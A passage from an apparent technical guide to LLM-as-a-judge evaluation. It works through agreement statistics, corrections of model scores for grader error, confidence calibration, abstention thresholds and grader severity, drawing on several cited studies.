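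This doesn't match the arithmetic. With chance agreement of one third, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 0.69 to bring kappa down to 0.51, which is impossible with three equally common labels. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement only on comparisons where people preferred one answer, leaving out those that people called ties. They don't say that the kappas include these ties, but they mention three balanced labels, which implies it.

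A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose people labelled 900 comparisons, 300 each as "A", "B" and "tie". A grader matches their labels on 510 of the 600 comparisons with a preferred answer (85%), but on only 100 of the 300 ties. Over all 900, its agreement is 610/900 (68%) and its kappa is 0.52. That is very close to what Gemini got.

If this is right, the correction for chance accounts for only about 8 of the 34 points for Gemini, and ties account for most of the rest. The low kappas would then mainly reflect how seldom graders and people agree on when two answers are equally good, which matters little to someone who needs pass-or-fail verdicts.

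Human ties can't explain everything, because JudgeBench has none and its kappas are also lower than they should be.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement | Kappa if all labels are equally common | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.849 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 0.964 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench | 0.956 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If one label were more common than the other on JudgeBench, the expected kappa would be lower, but that can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower raw agreement than Gemini (0.956) and a clearly higher kappa (0.88). With two labels and the same 350 items, the two graders' raw agreements and kappas are incompatible. Perhaps the raw figures also leave out items on which the grader itself declared a tie, though the paper describes no such rule. On RewardBench, where shuffling made the two labels about equally common, the reported kappas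 are all within about 0.04 of the values implied by the raw agreement.

The changes in rank do not depend on this problem. If we rank the graders by raw agreement instead of kappa, Llama still falls from seventh on MT-Bench to nineteenth on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 still rises from sixteenth to fourth. Norman and colleagues' advice to test a grader on at least two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness, is therefore still sound. Their advice to treat kappa as the main number is weaker, at least when the evaluator doesn't also report raw agreement on the same items.

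### Comparing the grader with a second human

A kappa of 0.6 may be poor if experts nearly always agree with one another, and good if they often don't, so it helps to have two or more people label the same answers independently. The grader's agreement with them can then be compared to their agreement with each other. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

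Graders have been less reliable at judging whether answers are correct in some recent work. In Chae and colleagues' study, the two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The grader agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.74 (see the table of results above).

The gap was much wider in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where Farinas, Garcia and colleagues built a chatbot to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2, once for correctness and once for whether the university's documents supported them. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers. The kappas here are *weighted*, meaning that scores of 1 and 2 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 2.

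| What they scored | Human with human | Grader with the humans' middle score |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the documents | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The chatbot ran on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that the university could host itself. Farinas and colleagues then repeated the test with the uncompressed model on a commercial service. The grader's kappa for correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and it gave exactly the humans' score on 30 of 43 answers, up from 18. Its kappa for whether the documents supported the answers hardly changed.

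Farinas and colleagues take this as evidence that graders agree better with people when the answers are better. They can't say what caused the change, because the two versions also ran on different services and different code. The grader may not have become more accurate on answers of a given quality, since a lenient grader makes fewer mistakes when fewer answers are wrong. In the running example, kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.68 when the share of correct answers goes from 20% to 60%, although the grader's two rates stay fixed.

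As a result, the grader missed most of the improvement. The average correctness score the humans gave rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while the grader's rose from 1.44 to about 1.48. These figures are rough because there were only 43 questions, but a university that relied on the grader would have concluded that the cheaper version was nearly as good.

The choice of prompt can matter just as much. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt, in 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and in 3 of 20 when it received a reference solution. GPT-4 is long out of date and 20 trials are very few, but the example shows why measured rates apply only to a particular combination of model, prompt and reference answers, and why a user who changes any of these has to measure again.

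### Can the grader replace a human reviewer?

German law exams are a hard case because experts disagree so much about the marks. Students write a long analysis of a set of facts, and examiners give it 0 to 18 points. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 23 examiners marked the same 15 exams. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

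Nagl and colleagues took 15 exam tasks and chose three solutions to each: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by an AI model. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each of the same 45 solutions a mark out of 100, using ten criteria and an expert's solution for reference.

The grader's mark differed from the mean of the three reviewers' marks by 10.8 points on average. The errors almost exactly cancelled out, so the grader's overall average was 0.01 points below the reviewers'. On this sample, the grader was therefore safe to use for estimating the average mark but less reliable for determining whether a student had passed, for which the kappa was 0.60.

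The three reviewers also disagreed with each other, and their highest and lowest marks were 23.9 points apart on average. This can't be compared directly with the grader's 10.8, because the full range of three marks is always wider than the distance from any one of them to the mean. Nagl and colleagues therefore used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025 for this kind of comparison.

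In this test, the evaluator sets aside one reviewer at a time and checks, for each solution, whether the grader's mark or that reviewer's mark is closer to the other reviewers' marks. The grader gets an allowance, here 15 percentage points, because it is cheaper than a person. It wins against the reviewer if it does at least as well after the allowance and the result is statistically significant. It passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

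| Grader | Reviewers beaten on human-written solutions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At most 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | At most 1 of 5 |

Two of the six graders passed when grading the human-written solutions, which included those written with AI help. All six did worse on the AI-written solutions, where GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers. Its marks also correlated less with the reviewers' marks (0.64 instead of 0.76).

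Both results are uncertain. Nagl and colleagues describe the two passes as a promising direction, not an established result, because the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of reviewers beaten runs from 15% to 95%. The sharp drop on AI-written solutions may be partly due to the small sample. There were only 15 of these solutions, compared with 30 human-written ones, and each reviewer had marked about nine of the 15 on average. A grader needs statistically significant evidence to win against a reviewer, and with nine solutions it could easily fall short even if it were as good as the reviewer. The lower correlation suggests a real difference as well, but it comes from the same 15 solutions.

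If the difference is real, it affects most uses of automated graders, since they nearly always mark text written by AI. AI-written solutions may be harder to mark because fluent legal prose can make a missing step hard to notice. A grader that has matched examiners on students' work still needs a separate test on the model's answers. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 labelled items per reviewer for this, several times as many as Nagl and colleagues had.

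## Correct a model's overall score for the grader's errors

In the running example, the grader passes 69% of the answers but only 60% are correct. A user who has measured the grader's two rates can remove this bias from the score, though the corrected score is less precise than the raw one looks.

### Working back from the pass rate

Let *s* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the grader's true-positive rate and *u* its true-negative rate. The grader passes a share *t* of the correct answers and a share 1 − *u* of the incorrect ones, so its overall pass rate *r* is:

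*r* = *ts* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)

In the example, that is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 0.69. The user knows *r*, *t* and *u*, and wants *s*. Rearranging gives:

*s* = (*r* + *u* − 1) / (*t* + *u* − 1)

The corrected score is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39/0.65, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

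The denominator, known as Youden's index, measures how well the grader separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Here it is 0.65, so a ten-point improvement in a model raises its pass rate by only 6.5 points. The index is zero for a grading program that passes every answer, so no correction is possible.

This grader overstates the scores of models that get fewer than about 86% of their answers right and understates the scores of models that do better. It would give a model with 20% correct answers a score of 43%, and one with 90% a score of 88.5%.

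### The margin of error after correction

In practice, the user only has estimates of *t* and *u* from a labelled sample. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers, and experts label another 200 drawn at random from the same model's output, finding 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The corrected score is then uncertain because of both samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as:

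[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² *u*(1 − *u*)/*m*₀ + *s*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* + *u* − 1)²

*n* is the number of graded answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct labelled answers. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00021, 0.00042 and 0.00014. The largest comes from the true-negative rate, which the user has measured on only 80 answers. Dividing the total by 0.65² gives 0.00184, and multiplying the square root of that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 8.4 points.

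That is worse than ignoring the grader and using only the experts' labels. The experts found 120 of the 200 labelled answers correct, which gives an estimate of 60% with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 6.8 points.

With the same data, *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the grader's pass rate on the 1,000 answers, 69%, and adds the average difference between label and verdict on the 200. If the grader passes 138 of the 200 and the experts accept 120, the average difference is −18/200, or −9 points. The estimate is then 69% − 9% = 60%, with a margin of 6.0 points.

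| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 69% | 2.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 60% | 8.4 points |
| The 200 labels alone | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 60% | 5.3 points |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin and is the only estimate whose interval misses the truth.

The error-rate correction does badly mainly because it divides by 0.65. Without that division, the margin would be 5.5 points. The division is needed to undo the grader's compression of the scores, but it also enlarges every sampling error. The correction also uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and leaves out the direct evidence that 60% of the labelled answers were correct. Running the grader on more answers would not help much, because even with an unlimited number the margin would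 be 7.2 points, still wider than for the labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference involves no such division. It improves on using the labels alone because label and verdict agree on 85% of answers, where the difference between them is exactly zero. The differences therefore vary less than the labels do (a variance of 0.14 instead of 0.24), so the average of 200 differences is more precise than the average of 200 labels. The 1,000 graded answers add a little uncertainty, but not enough to cancel the gain.

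With a bad enough grader, the differences would vary more than the labels, and the plain method would be worse than using the labels alone. The tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = share correct among the labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on the graded answers − pass rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and λ = 0 uses the labels alone. The best λ here is 0.61, which reduces the margin to 5.3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the plain method has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction, and that no method can do better than the tuned version for pass-or-fail verdicts. Maximum likelihood, which estimates the model's score and the grader's two rates together, also gives a margin of 5.3 points here. *Robust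 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* develops a constrained form of maximum likelihood that can also allow the grader's rates to vary between groups of answers.

### When the error-rate correction is the better choice

The error-rate correction still has one advantage over plain prediction-powered inference, in that it works even when the labelled sample contains a different share of correct answers from the graded set. Suppose the experts labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, perhaps to balance the sample. The grader would pass 95 of the correct answers and 30 of the incorrect ones, 62.5% in all. The average difference between label and verdict would be 50% − 62.5% = −12.5 points, so plain prediction-powered inference would give 69% − 12.5% = 56.5%. The error-rate correction would still give 60%, because the grader's two rates are the same in both sets.

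Lee and colleagues tested the correction by simulating a grader with a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 70%, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. They tried 21 true scores from 0 to 100% and repeated each case 10,000 times. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time at every score. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few scores where the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

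They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers estimated the win rates of six models, using a random tenth of the data as the labelled sample. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate two models of similar quality.

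According to Lee and colleagues, the corrected score can be more precise than an estimate from the labels alone, but only if the grader is good. If the two rates are equal and the number of graded answers is unlimited, both must exceed about 85%. At 90% each, the corrected score is more precise for models that score between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, the labels alone give a more precise estimate, because very high and very low scores are easy to estimate from them.

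The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the graded ones. The researchers note that features such as an answer's length or style could also affect the verdict. If one model writes longer or more confident answers than another, the grader's error rates may differ between the two models.

### How a correction can reverse a comparison

Suppose model A gets 60% of its answers right and model B gets 65%. The grader passes 95% of the correct answers from both. It fails 70% of B's wrong answers but only 55% of A's, perhaps because A's mistakes are harder to spot. The user has labelled only B's answers and applies the grader's error rates on B to both models.

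| | True score | Pass rate | Corrected with B's rates | Corrected with the model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 75% | 69% | 60% |
| Model B | 65% | 72% | 65% | 65% |

The raw pass rates already put the wrong model ahead by about three points, and the correction widens the lead. Wrong answers make up 40% of A's total, and the grader passes an extra 15% of them, so A's pass rate is six points higher than the grader's error rates on B would predict. The formula counts those six points as real ability and divides them by 0.65, which adds 9.2 points to A's score.

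*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any method that shares one labelled set between models has this problem, and that the problem grows as the grader gets worse. With a Youden's index of 0.3, a six-point discrepancy would become 20 points. In one set of simulations, the true gap between two models was five points. When the index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw pass rates.

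Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two larger models graded the answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but with Mistral Large as the grader most of the estimates pointed the other way:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
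| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Someone who used the shared correction would have concluded with apparent confidence that Qwen was far better. Measuring the grader separately for each model would have given them reason to doubt that conclusion, since Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. At 0.09, the verdicts are barely better than random, so the correction with separate rates has an interval more than 100 points wide.

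Tuned prediction-powered inference found the right winner but overstated its lead by ten points. It gives a poor grader very little weight, so the estimate depended mostly on the labelled questions. The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, led to a similar overestimate of +13.7 points. An unlucky sample of labelled questions would explain why both estimates were too high.

The shared correction can fail even when the grader isn't this bad. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and the index was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the index for each model, but only as a warning sign, since a good index doesn't prove that sharing the correction is safe. When the index looks bad, the evaluator should make a weaker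 claim rather than search for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

Developers are most tempted to share error rates between models when they release a new version of a model and already have labels for the old one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on coding agents, programs in which a language model edits software by itself. Three graders judged fixes to 250 SWE-bench Verified problems, and Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions. Correcting the new version's score with the grader's error rates on the old version increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

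Some of that increase is probably noise, since the division also enlarges sampling errors. The labels came from the benchmark's own tests, many of which OpenAI has found faulty, and human review of the fixes is still pending. But Li also found that the graders accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable, even after allowing for which problems it had failed. The same happened with eight configurations of a different agent. This pattern would make old error rates misleading, and it may well arise because better agents make mistakes that are harder to spot.

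High agreement between grader and labels does not rule out a reversal either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which a grader ranks models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a grader answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks other models by whether they agree with it. It gets 80% right. Model C gets those questions right plus another 5% of the total, and model D gets them right plus another 10%. C disagrees with the grader only on its extra 5%, so it scores 95%. D scores only 90%, because it corrects more of the grader's mistakes and each correction is marked wrong.

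### Fourteen lenient graders

In *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tried to correct graders that pass almost everything. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. One model's labels existed before the study, and labelling the feedback from the other five took about 200 hours.

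Most of the graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25% has a Youden's index of 0.21, so correcting its pass rate would multiply any error in that rate by almost five.

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the graders' votes. The worst single grader missed a model's true score by 17.6 points. A simple majority vote only reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After repairs brought that share down to 3.5%, the largest error was 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which marked feedback invalid if at least four of the fourteen graders did, reduced it to 2.8 points.

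The veto gives an accurate total even though it failed only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, it wrongly passes about 5.2% of all items and wrongly fails about 4.2%, so the mistakes nearly cancel. For a model with only 60% valid feedback, the same veto would give a score of about 85%. The threshold of four suits models that are nearly always right, and a user would need labels to choose a threshold for other models. No threshold could fully fix this, since more than a quarter of the invalid feedback was passed by every grader.

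The team's other method extends the error-rate equation. Each pair of grader and model has a pass rate, which depends on the model's score and the grader's two rates. Fourteen graders and fourteen models give 196 pass rates and 42 unknowns, and a computer searches for the values that fit best. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient graders marking mediocre models produce nearly the same pass rates as accurate graders marking good ones. Labels for one model made this method about as good as the best vote. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

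Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement over the veto, but they are comparing an average error of 1.2 points, over six tests with one held-out model each, with the veto's worst error of 2.8 points among six models. The test was also easy, because five of the six labelled models scored between 92.8% and 95.4%, and the sixth scored 86.5%. Guessing that each model's score was the median of the other five would have been wrong by only 1.8 points on average, without using a grader. The method also assumes that each grader's rates are the same for every model, which Fiedler and Li found untrue in their tests.

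A user with many graders may still do better to keep them all than to pick a few. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared selecting the most accurate graders with using every grader and adjusting for each one's measured errors. Using all of them was at least as good in nearly every comparison. The exception was a benchmark where two graders did worse than chance.

### How many expert labels a grader can save

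Since every method needs labels, a grader is useful to the extent that it makes each label go further. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit. With an unlimited number of graded answers, the best unbiased method makes each label worth up to this many labels used alone:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the running example, ρ² is 0.47 and the factor is 1.9, so 200 labels with the grader are worth at most 380 without it.

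The main theorem applies when the grader agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 and the factor can't exceed 2.

For example, a model might get 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a grader might misjudge 100 of the 1,000. At best, the grader fails all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones. Half of its fails are then false alarms, and each label is worth 1.8 labels without the verdicts. At worst, the grader passes every answer, including the 100 wrong ones. Its verdicts then save no labels, even though they still agree with the labels 90% of the time.

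Dorner and colleagues found the same limit in practice with models available in 2024. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often far below 2. They also cite earlier uses of prediction-powered inference where the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

The theorem's limit depends on conditions that a user may be able to change. It assumes that grading is about as hard as answering. A grader with a reliable answer key may make far fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a fraction ε as many, the limit rises to 2/ε, so with a tenth as many mistakes each label could be worth up to 20. Graders that give probabilities instead of plain verdicts can also do better, but they too have a proven limit of 2 when the grader is no better than the model. The theorem also assumes that the user draws the labelled answers at random.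 Sampling separately from different groups of questions may save more labels, but in the researchers' tests it rarely more than doubled the value of a label at the frontier.

Better graders alone will not remove the limit, because it depends on how the grader compares with the model it marks, and developers most want to test their newest models. Allowing biased methods does not help much either, since the large-sample result from Chen and colleagues does not assume the method is unbiased.

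The savings can be even smaller when the user wants to compare two versions of a model. In Li's study, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the grader made the interval for the difference only 5% narrower, the same effect as labelling about nine more tasks. Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and a grader that is accurate overall may not help much on those.

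*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the same overlap. If the old and new versions give the same answer, that answer can't change the difference between their scores, so experts label only the answers that differ. A grader can rank these to help decide which to check first. A bad grader may waste some labels, but it can't invalidate the result, because the method always leaves some chance of checking the answers it ranks low. If two versions give the same answer to 80% of the questions, the user needs about a fifth as many labels. The method works best for short answers, because two models rarely give the same long answer.

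## Check the grader's confidence, severity and stability

Error rates describe a grader's verdicts as a group, but many graders can also give a confidence for each verdict. Accurate confidences would help a user decide which verdicts to check. Graders that give scores may mark everything too high or too low. Verdicts can also change when someone reruns the grader or the developer updates the model, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

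| Fault | How to find it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence does not match accuracy | Compare confidence with trusted labels | Adjust the confidence, or accept only verdicts above a tested threshold |
| Scores are too high or too low by a constant amount | Compare scores with expert scores on a fixed set of items | Subtract the average difference |
| Verdicts change between runs | Grade the same items several times | Average the scores or take a majority vote |
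| Verdicts change between versions | Regrade the fixed set after each update | Measure the average difference again |

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the grader for a percentage. You can also run it ten times and count how often it gives the same verdict, so eight passes out of ten count as 80% confidence.

A user may also be able to read the confidence from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the grader must answer A or B, and gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.15, its confidence in A is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes using linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity.

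### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a grader gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 78 are right, and 100 at 70%, of which 66 are right. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

0.5 × |0.78 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.66 − 0.70| = 0.08

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 70%, they add 0.09 and 0.49. The score is therefore:

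(78 × 0.01 + 22 × 0.81 + 66 × 0.09 + 34 × 0.49) / 200 = 0.206

Lower is better for both measures, but a low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful. This grader is right 72% of the time overall. If it reported 72% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the confidence which verdicts to check. Its Brier score would be 0.202. If it reported 78% for the first group and 66% for the second, the calibration error would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.198 because the confidence would distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

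Calibration error also depends on how the evaluator groups the verdicts. If 82 of the verdicts at 70% had been right, the error would be 0.12 with two groups but zero with one, because overall confidence and accuracy would both average 80%. Chance also adds error, so even a perfectly calibrated grader would show an error of about 0.03 on average with two groups of 100, and more with smaller groups. It is therefore best to report the Brier score and the size of each group as well.

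### How overconfident graders are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of answers in JudgeBench. The table gives the calibration error of six of these models. The paper does not report token probabilities for Claude or Gemini.

| Grader | Stated percentage | Agreement over ten runs | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
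| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Some of these error estimates are probably too high. Tian and colleagues found that Llama was right 42% of the time, although guessing would be right half the time, and Norman and colleagues found it right on 66.4% of JudgeBench. The first figure is lower possibly because Tian and colleagues counted a verdict as right only if the grader chose the better answer in both orders of presentation. Even if Llama's accuracy was really 66%, its stated confidence was more than 20 points too high.

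For nine of the 14 models, measuring confidence by agreement across ten runs gave a larger calibration error than using the percentage the model stated. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time, but its calibration error of 0.35 for agreement implies that about 98% of its runs agreed with the majority, so when it was wrong, it usually repeated the same mistake.

A grader's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help identify which verdicts are more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence above 90% for 38% of the pairs, and 83% of those verdicts were right. That is lower than the stated confidence, but 20 percentage points above its average accuracy.

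A user with some labels can use them to adjust the grader's confidence. *Temperature scaling* turns a confidence into odds, takes the logarithm, divides it by a constant *T*, and converts the result back. With *T* = 1.6, 90% becomes 80% and 70% becomes 63%, which reduces the calibration error in the example from 0.08 to about 0.02. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so it can't help a user choose which ones to check first.

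The adjustment may not work on a different kind of question. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 graders for the probability that an answer was correct, across eight kinds of task including mathematics, code and summaries. The eight small models in the main test had an average calibration error of 0.39. Temperature scaling fitted on one task and applied to another reduced this to 0.28, but made the Brier score worse in 13% of cases. *Platt scaling*, which fits two constants instead of one, made 34% of cases worse when moved between tasks. Fitting temperature scaling on just 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced the error to 0.25 and made 9% of cases worse.

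These are averages over weak graders, with only 40 answers per task. The one leading commercial model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with a much better Brier score (0.23 compared with 0.41). Platt scaling fitted on another task made its score worse by 0.05, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount.

A grader's confidence can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another, even if the same share of answers is correct on both. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a grader gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%. Those figures are exactly right on one task but reversed on another, where the answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Half the answers are correct on each task, but the calibration error is zero on the first and 0.5 on the second.

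### Leave uncertain verdicts to a person

A user can accept only the verdicts above some confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. The grader is said to *abstain* on the verdicts that are sent on. In the example of 200 verdicts, accepting only those with 90% confidence would raise the accuracy of the accepted verdicts from 72% to 78% and leave 100 for people to check. A user who assumed that 90% confidence meant 90% accuracy would expect 10 errors among the 100 accepted verdicts, but there would be 22.

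*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead uses labelled comparisons to choose the threshold. The user sets how often accepted verdicts must agree with people, for example 90% of the time, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, for example 10%. The method starts from a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the accepted verdicts and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance. It stops before that limit exceeds the 10% disagreement that the target allows.

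The allowance for chance can be large in a small sample. If 22 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 28%, so the user can claim only 72% agreement rather than the 78% observed. With 220 wrong out of 1,000, the limit falls to about 24%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. They drew 500 labelled comparisons at random, used them to set the threshold, and checked the agreement on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times.

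| Rule for accepting verdicts | Share accepted | Trials that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 verdicts at 90% confidence or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest threshold that worked on the GPT-4 labels | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full method, with cheaper models grading first | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third rule uses labels but doesn't account for chance, so it misses the target about half the time. The full method reaches the target in about 90% of trials, as promised, but leaves people to judge 44% of the comparisons. The models are now obsolete, but the statistical method doesn't depend on which model does the grading.

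The guarantee assumes that the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the same kind as those the grader will mark. The proof doesn't cover setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others, but when the researchers tried this, they still met the target more than 90% of the time. The search also relies on disagreement tending to rise as the threshold falls.

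The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human raters, not the correctness of the answers. It applies to accepted verdicts as a group, so agreement on hard comparisons may be lower than the guaranteed level.

Sending uncertain verdicts to another model is cheaper than sending them to a person, but less useful. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return probabilities without any text. Their confidence helped predict their errors on most of the sets graded on a scale, and ordinary LLM graders cost 16 to 357 times as much. Yet passing the uncertain verdicts to an LLM improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when the researchers used the correct labels to choose the confidence threshold. A combination can beat the second grader only on answers that the first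 gets right and the second gets wrong, and there were few of these because the graders shared so many errors. The LLMs repeated more than 85% of each model's most confident errors, compared with the roughly half expected if the errors were independent.

### Measure severity with anchor items

Severity is a grader's constant tendency to score higher or lower than the trusted labels. Correlation can't detect it, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

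In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of 12 graders, choosing the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The graders marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays; the provider of the twelfth withdrew it during the study. All the essays came from public collections of student writing, so the same graders may be more or less severe on answers written by AI.

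| Grader | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest grader are 219 points apart, although all 12 correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, the third harshest. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. This makes the zero point in the table uncertain but doesn't affect the spread between graders.

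Such an offset matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human graders but failed with Nova Lite.

To correct the offset, a user can have experts score a fixed set of *anchor items*, find the average difference between the grader's scores and theirs, and subtract it from the grader's other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor set, in a part of the study that was not pre-registered. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, averaged over the graders.

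| Anchor essays | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
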